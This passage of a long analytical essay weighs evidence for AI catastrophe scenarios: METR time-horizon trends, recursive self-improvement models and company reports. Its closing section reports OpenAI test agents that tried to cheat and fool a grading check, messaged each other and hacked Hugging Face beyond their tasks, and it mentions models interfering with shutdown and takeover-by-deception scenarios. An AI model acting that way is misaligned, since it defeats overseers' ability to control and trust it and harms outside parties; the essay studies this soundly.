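The growth is much harder to dismiss. The rise from 3.5 minutes to twelve hours in 35 months is an increase of about 206 times, or 7.7 doublings, one every four and a half months. Published estimates of the doubling time range from three months to seven. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reports a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and a possibly faster pace since 2024. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but a correction in March lowered some recent results by up to a fifth. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026)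 relays a report by The Information that the doubling time was about 3.6 months after an update on 20 November.

Much of the difference comes from where each calculation starts, and part of it may come from the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a large gain. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so trend lines that begin in 2023 probably exaggerate how fast ability grew, while lines that begin in 2025 don't have this problem.

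Another reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (LessWrong, 2026), tested the human timings by allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the timings could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

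By the spring of 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because when a system passes nearly every test, METR can't tell whether its ability slightly or greatly exceeds what the tests require.

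METR responded with its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. These additions make it possible to give a figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, although people have timed few tasks that long.

### A broader index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and jointly estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This lets Epoch compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common. The scale is arbitrary, like that of a thermometer, so a score of 150 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 75.

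Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimates.

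The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the rule of thumb was fitted to METR's results. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of progress and found it in three, all of which mainly measure programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries many answers and is rewarded for the right ones. Progress may be slower where answers are harder to check.

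Individual benchmarks can stop being useful within a few years. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. In October 2023 the best model fixed about 2 per cent of them, and by the end of 2025 the best models were fixing more than 80 per cent of a checked subset. But in February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test had lost its value. Its auditors had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59 per cent of the 138 difficult problems they examined had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. The improvement was surely real, because it was too large to be luck, but the last few points on such a curve are a poor measure of ability.

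### Extending the line to a working month

A forecaster might use the METR trend to ask when an AI system will complete a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so the number of doublings still to go was

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

This takes about 15 months (until May 2027) at one doubling every four months, and about 27 months (until May 2028) at one every seven months.

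The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The faster schedule takes 20 months if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's range, but five months if it was 66 hours. The required success rate also matters, because the calculation assumes a system that fails half the time. At 80 per cent success, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of only about four hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. That puts the date around the beginning of 2028, even at the faster pace.

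The calculation also assumes that a month-long task differs from a day-long one only in length. During a real month-long project, a customer may change his mind, a colleague may leave, and the original goal may turn out to be wrong. METR chooses tasks without these complications so that it can score them fairly.

Finally, extrapolating the trend means assuming that the line will stay straight on its logarithmic scale, the kind of assumption Alfred Nordmann distrusted in technology forecasts. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. It decided against this because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the level at which the curve flattens. These are good reasons not to publish an upper limit, but they don't show that there isn't one. Aircraft speeds, for example, rose for about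 seventy years after the Wright brothers, until an American SR-71 flew at about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976, a record no jet has officially beaten since.

AI companies have kept up their pace partly by spending far more on computing power each year, and spending can't keep growing that fast forever. Some of the recent speed may also come from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which will slow once it takes up much of the budget. Still, four more doublings would be a modest extension of a trend that has already lasted for more than seven. An extrapolation to a thousand-year task would be much less reliable.

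### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict progress on a test of competition mathematics. They expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13 per cent, but it was 50.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also came to think her forecast of the time horizon was too low. In January 2026 she guessed that the best 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this already felt much too conservative. METR's November update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at a working week, which is about the top of her range.

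Other forecasters expected too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring them. Hinton could have been right about some image tests and still wrong about the job, since radiologists do more than classify images. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but there were none.

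"AI 2027" predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85 per cent by the end of August 2025, but it was about 75 per cent. According to a commenter in the thread that tdo started, one of the paper's curves put the 80 per cent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against that curve. No model reached four hours in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview did in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months out. After that, the curve rose much faster than the models improved, and by late 2026 it had them completing tasks that take people months.

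Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has since become more alarmed again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing this autumn that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, seems to be coming "in 2027 after all". One reason for the alarm is that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a METR finding reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure properly.

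This record supports wide margins of error more than it supports either side. People who extended measured curves by a year or two did fairly well, and sometimes underestimated progress. The worst errors came from people who saw AI acquiring a skill and predicted that it would take over a whole occupation. Most doomsday scenarios include a similar leap.

### Tests are easier than work

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that parts of METR's graph made sense but thought that an intriguing graph need not mean very much. One reason for doubt is that the time a task takes a person is an odd measure of how hard it is for a machine. A person needs a second to see whether a cup is about to fall off a table, and several hours to multiply two very long numbers by hand. Computers could do the longer task in the 1940s but struggled with the shorter one for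 decades afterwards.

METR partly tested this in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by estimating horizons for other kinds of work, such as mathematics, operating a computer by looking at its screen, and self-driving. It found broadly similar exponential growth across these fields but very different levels, so no single number of hours describes what an AI system can do. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

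Naam makes a more damaging comparison using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents used by their own staff succeed at real tasks. He calculates that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from the capabilities index and METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

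Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, which favors the agents. A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the forecast date will keep getting later.

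OpenAI's figures show fast improvement on longer tasks. In March its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by the autumn they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 per cent to 35 per cent. The results depend heavily on the kind of work, according to iXBT. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run models.

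OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents. The success rate understates the improvement if researchers give better agents harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid the tasks that agents fail. Naam's argument about slow growth has the same weakness because it depends on the same data.

Two other recent tests point in different directions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the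 older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A better model therefore made people faster at a realistic job, but this was a pilot with a single task, and success at that task is easy to measure by timing the program.

Judgement seems to be a weakness of AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system could not take over the world by writing code alone. It would also have to judge whom to trust, when to act and whether a plan was going wrong, with no automatic way to check its answers.

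### How much reliability would a catastrophe need?

GPT-5's time horizon is already much shorter at 80 per cent success than at 50 per cent, and people expect far more than 80 per cent from a surgeon or a bank. Extending its fitted curve to 99 per cent cuts the horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes, the 50 per cent figure, to about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects them to grow at about the same rate as the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, since those have risen together.

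Modest reliability may be enough for some kinds of harm. An attacker who has an even chance of breaking into a computer, and loses nothing by failing, has a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five independent attempts. Repetition helps less than this suggests, though, because a model may fail at the same task every time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied only on the rest.

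A secret takeover would need much more reliability than a burglary. The system in "AI 2027" has to deceive its makers for years, and one mistake might lead them to switch it off. A plan with 20 steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, succeeds about once in 87 tries. The time horizon is therefore more worrying as evidence about misuse and cyberattacks than about a long conspiracy by machines.

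### Biology and neuroscience have curves too

Steep measured trends are not unique to AI. Companies charged roughly ten dollars for each letter of a synthetic gene around 2000, and less than ten cents by the late 2010s. The price halved about every two and a half years over that period, although it seems to have fallen more slowly since.

Cheap DNA is relevant to engineered pandemics because it lets more people build a virus whose genetic sequence is already known. In 2018 a Canadian team reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA it had ordered for about $100,000. But nobody has a design for a pathogen that could cause extinction, and the falling price of DNA does not measure progress toward one.

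In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of brain cells neuroscientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Microscopes have since made faster progress possible, and in 2021 a team at Rockefeller University recorded about a million cells in a mouse. A human brain has about 86 billion. Reaching that number would take about 16 more doublings, or over a century at the old rate.

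Even if the number of recorded brain cells reached 86 billion, nobody would be much closer to controlling a population. The Rockefeller method needs a window in the skull and brain cells genetically altered to glow. The obstacles to mass mind control are surgery, cooperation and the difficulty of changing what somebody wants, and recording more cells reduces none of them.

The measured trend in AI is more closely connected to the danger than the trends in other fields are. To kill most people against its makers' wishes, an AI system would have to carry out a long series of actions without help, and METR's time horizon measures something like that ability in one kind of work. Longer horizons in cybersecurity also matter directly, because breaking into computers is a step in many scenarios. A system that could only manage three-minute tasks would not be a plausible doomsday threat, so longer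 horizons remove a real obstacle, while cheaper genes and better recordings from mice leave the main difficulty in their fields' scenarios unchanged.

Measured trends do set the AI scenarios apart, though by less than the graphs suggest. Like warnings about global warming, the AI scenarios have a measured trend behind them. There is moderately good reason to expect that trend to continue for a year or two, as long as companies can keep buying computers. But none of the graphs shows how the trend would lead to the harm.

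Engineered pandemics are almost the reverse of AI scenarios. Their price trend is not very informative, but epidemiologists understand the mechanism well and have seen it operate. Someone who trusts AI scenarios only because of measured trends should worry more about biology than its trends would suggest.

### Capability and power

According to Mother Jones, Cotra has said that after a period of rapid self-improvement, AI systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". METR's graph does not measure that kind of power, so her claim also depends on AI systems' abilities turning into power.

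In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument that gains in AI capability usually don't lead to large real-world effects, or not quickly. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can stay in charge of it, not that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity as a normal technology. They treat inventing better methods, making useful products and adopting those products as separate steps, and adoption has its own speed limits. For example, factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings, machines and workers.

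Narayanan and Kapoor think capability becomes dangerous only when it comes with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People can limit the power they give to a capable system, as they already do with capable employees. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would be worst. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital, and failures like that make doctors and regulators careful.

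The argument is strong against the idea that a superintelligent system would run the economy within months of its invention. It is weaker against a system that can act without anyone adopting it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company that had not bought them, approved them or reorganized its work around them. However, as Melanie Mitchell pointed out, OpenAI's staff could have switched the agents off.

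So the disagreement is partly about how much people will hand over to AI, and how soon. Kapoor and Narayanan expect caution, which is common in hospitals but less so in AI companies. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. OpenAI is unusually eager to use its own product, so a power company will probably take longer. But a dangerous system would most likely appear first on an AI company's own computers.

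## Could AI research speed itself up in a way other fields cannot?

AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones. If AI took over the research completely, progress might become much faster than recent trends suggest, because each improvement to the AI would also make it a better researcher. Many doomsday scenarios depend on this speedup. In "AI 2027", AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in less than a year, before anyone has learned to control it.

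### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

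The idea has been close to science fiction from the start. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine may need longer for each new design than it needed for the last, in which case improvement would continue without an explosion. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. Good's reasoning alone can't establish whether it is true.

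The usual name for this process is now recursive self-improvement, which means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the term in the 2000s. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote that paper complain that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for research that needs no people. The weaker kind of feedback has been going on for years, so a claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" may describe nothing new.

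### A model of the feedback

A small model shows when the feedback would lead to an explosion. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same computers do twice as much research. Let C be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that researchers have put in so far. Suppose that

S = C^r.

The exponent r measures how much research effort improves the software. Doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

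Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort per year is proportional to S. Doubling S then has two effects. The systems get through twice as much research in a year, but they have also used up the easier ideas, and the next doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before it:

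2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

At r = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort, but researchers work twice as fast, so it takes about 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes about 1.35 times as long. At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

Small differences in r add up. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, take the following times:

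| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 53 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | about 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | about 3.3 years |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, a little over nine years at r = 1.2. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

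It also makes the strong assumptions that AI replaces every researcher, that software twice as good is worth twice as many researchers, and that r stays the same as the easy ideas run out.

### What the estimates of r show

If research effort and software have both been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which means the software becomes three times as efficient. They assume that research inputs, such as staff and computers for experiments, also triple each year. The two growth rates are therefore about equal, which puts r at about 1, the dividing line.

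That answer depends heavily on the numbers used. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, covering every stage of training, that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, r would be about 2.1.

Earlier estimates vary just as widely. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI studied several kinds of software and estimated values of around 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision. A year later Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research group Forethought, made a central guess of 1.2 for AI, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 60 per cent as long at the top. The central guesses slightly favour acceleration, but they are too uncertain to carry much weight.

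The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew enormously. If bigger computers caused some of the improvement attributed to better software, r is lower than estimated.

### Copying a thing does not improve it

Self-replication differs from recursive self-improvement, though both involve doubling. Eric Drexler's assemblers, the machines in the grey goo scenario, would keep doubling in number until they ran out of matter or energy. But the millionth assembler would be no better at building assemblers than the first, so the doubling time would never get shorter.

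Bacteria already do this. *E. coli* cells in a flask can double every 20 minutes, but they run out of food overnight.

Living things improve through evolution as they multiply, but slowly. Since 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his successors have been growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in the laboratory. After 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor, and the gains had become smaller over time. A fitter bacterium is no better at designing bacteria, because its mutations are still random. An engineered virus or a mirror bacterium would be dangerous because it spreads, even if it never got better at spreading.

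Technologies fairly commonly help to improve themselves, as Forethought acknowledges. Good lathes help engineers make better lathes. Computer chips are a more telling example, because engineers use computers to design them. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. People often rightly cite this as proof that ideas get harder to find, but transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by only about 7 per cent, which implies an r of around 5.

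Under the model, chip research should have sped up explosively. It didn't, because better chips did only a small part of a chip designer's job, and companies still had to hire people to do the rest. The assumption that AI could replace its own researchers separates it from other fields. An assembler or a gene synthesiser could not replace the researchers who develop it, and so far AI has replaced its own only in part.

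AI is also limited by matter and energy. A company can copy a program almost for free, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run. Better software gets more work out of the chips a company already has, but nobody knows how much more is possible.

### Chips, data and people who have to say yes

AI researchers spend much of their time training small models to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its products. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments.

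How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Suppose automation gives a company a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips. If labour and computing matter equally and each can partly replace the other, so that output rises with the square root of each, research would go about 32 times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, research would hardly speed up. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried in 2025 to find out which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

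New methods may also need bigger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods made initial training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might produce excellent ideas that nobody could use yet. The world's stock of AI chips is now more than tripling each year, but that growth depends on factories, power stations and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

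The evidence is mixed on how much a shortage of data would matter. The researcher Beren Millidge thinks that most progress in method is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Others have argued that most progress in method lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage matter less. AI can produce endless programming exercises and mark them automatically, but it can't so easily produce a record of ten years spent running a hospital.

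Cunningham and colleagues therefore take seriously the possibility of a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at programming and mathematics but not at messier work. This would fit poorly with the doomsday scenarios, because a system could be very good at improving its own code and still lack the judgement that a secret takeover would require.

Even within AI research, the work that AI does badly will limit the overall speedup. If two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI reduces one stage's use to zero, the total falls only by half. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and after that more robots of the same height don't help.

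Human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than the staff can check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code took four fifths of the time on a project and review took the rest, even instant writing would make the project only five times as fast.

Human approval slows research down, but unlike a shortage of chips, it is a limit that a company can choose to remove, by letting AI check the work of AI. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal that people can no longer monitor AI agents without help from AI. A company in a race has a strong reason to approve more work with less review, even though human approval is one of the main ways people could notice that something had gone wrong. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June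 2026, acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case against the idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argued that such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, which its leading defenders, Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, hadn't provided.

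One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in chip-making. This is true, but the model above already allows for it. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78 per cent more effort than the last, and progress still accelerates. The objection works only if ideas get harder fast enough to push r below 1, and r for chips seems to have been far above 1.

Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, have gained playing strength at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. A defender can reply that this depends on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so it is hard for either side to say whether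 it grows slowly or quickly.

Physical limits will eventually stop AI research from speeding itself up, because transistors can't be smaller than atoms and data centres need power. But if software could become a thousand times as efficient before reaching a limit, that limit would do little to protect anyone from what happened before then.

His point about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer. One slow step can hold back a whole process, and AI research has several steps that might do this. Someone who thinks AI research could speed itself up can reply only that AI might learn to do the slow steps too, which is possible but isn't evidence that it will.

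Thorstad was right that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom had mostly offered reasoning where they needed measurements. His arguments make a vast and sustained intelligence explosion look doubtful. They are weaker against a spurt that lasts a year or two before hitting a bottleneck, and such a spurt might be enough to produce a system its makers don't understand.

### What the companies reported in 2026

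Until recently there was no data on this question. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise only at a high level. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models.

A quarter of the work is a lot, but removing it need not make research much faster. If those tasks used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now take none, and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's report, released with its model Claude Opus 5.5, that it had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities index has recently risen almost twice as fast as before is less reassuring, though nobody yet knows whether the faster rise will last.

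Other figures point the same way, and almost all of them come from the companies too:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared the research decisions of people and AI, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.
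- OpenAI's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February to roughly $600 a day in late August, on a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) describes.

The code and spending figures measure activity rather than discoveries. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code has not necessarily had eight times as many good ideas, and a researcher who spends $600 a day may be wasting some of it. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but Anthropic ran that test itself.

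CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that what the public knows about AI speeding up AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies have reason to exaggerate their progress to please investors, and to play it down because it may worry regulators. In an outside study of four attempts at research by AI systems working alone, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found that the systems were weak both at choosing ideas and at carrying them out.

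### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to test whether AI progress could accelerate without more people or computers. They concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for this, though it seems to be getting stronger.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would also have to double the amount of research a company gets done, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15 per cent.

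To estimate the actual gain, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research by a little under half.

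The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. METR surveyed technical workers more widely and got answers between 1.4 and 2. These lower figures seem to support the conclusion, but a higher value of r would weaken it. If r were 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of software progress implies, a doubling of efficiency would need to increase research by only 39 per cent, and Anthropic's figure would exceed that threshold. With a twofold gain in productivity, it would still fall well short. The calculation also averages over more than a year, and the latest points on the index may have been worth more than the first ones.

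So the result is reasonable evidence that no explosion was under way by the summer of 2026, but poor evidence about 2027. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips, so feedback that is too weak on its own might be strong enough with the extra revenue. This loop would be slower than improving software, because it requires building chips and data centres.

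### The warning of 28 September

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the most prominent statement of the danger, a paper published on 28 September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, which is far more modest than a quantity going to infinity.

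Their main argument is that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because companies can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side. Only a few thousand people do research on the most advanced AI. They think this larger workforce could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but they call the evidence for this "preliminary". The square root example shows that a thousand times as many researchers could produce anything from a very large speed-up to almost none, depending on how much a shortage of chips holds the research back.

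The authors don't claim that an explosion is certain. They list several developments that could prevent one, including limits on computing and training runs that take too long (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). But they also expect automation to go much further soon, and they think that within two years AI could take over most research projects that now last months (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*).

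Clark's own estimate, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), is a chance of 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved. In August 2025 METR asked forecasters a related question, whether growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8 per cent. Those forecasts are now more than a year old, and they concern a different question from Clark's, since someone could expect AI to automate all of the research and still expect the shortage of chips to keep progress from speeding up much.

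People could find out which of these views is right by tracking both AI's share of the research at a company and the pace of progress. If AI's share rises towards 100 per cent while the pace stays about the same, something else is holding the research back. If the pace doubles, then doubles again in less time, with no matching increase in chips or staff, the feedback has become strong enough to sustain itself. At present only the companies can see both figures clearly.

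## Which steps from today's AI to catastrophe have been observed, and which are assumed?

Even an AI system that improved very quickly would have to take several more steps before it could kill everyone. In most of the scenarios, it acts against its makers' wishes, breaks into computers it isn't allowed to use, prevents people from switching it off, obtains a physical means of killing, and keeps running after the people who maintained it are dead. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted against their makers' wishes and broke into the computers of real companies. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests. Nobody has seen an AI system obtain a physical means of killing everyone or keep itself running without people to maintain it.

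### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

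In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events for METR during six days at OpenAI's offices. They traced much of the trouble to faults in the test. Some tasks were impossible, which the designers had not realised, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours the agents could produce the right flag without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the program marking the test would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not found the flag in the intended way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

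Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was marked. On either account, they were trying to pass a test rather than gain power. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

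That is less comforting than it sounds, because the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some also risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to benefit the group, although some of these agents already expected to be disqualified and so had little to lose.

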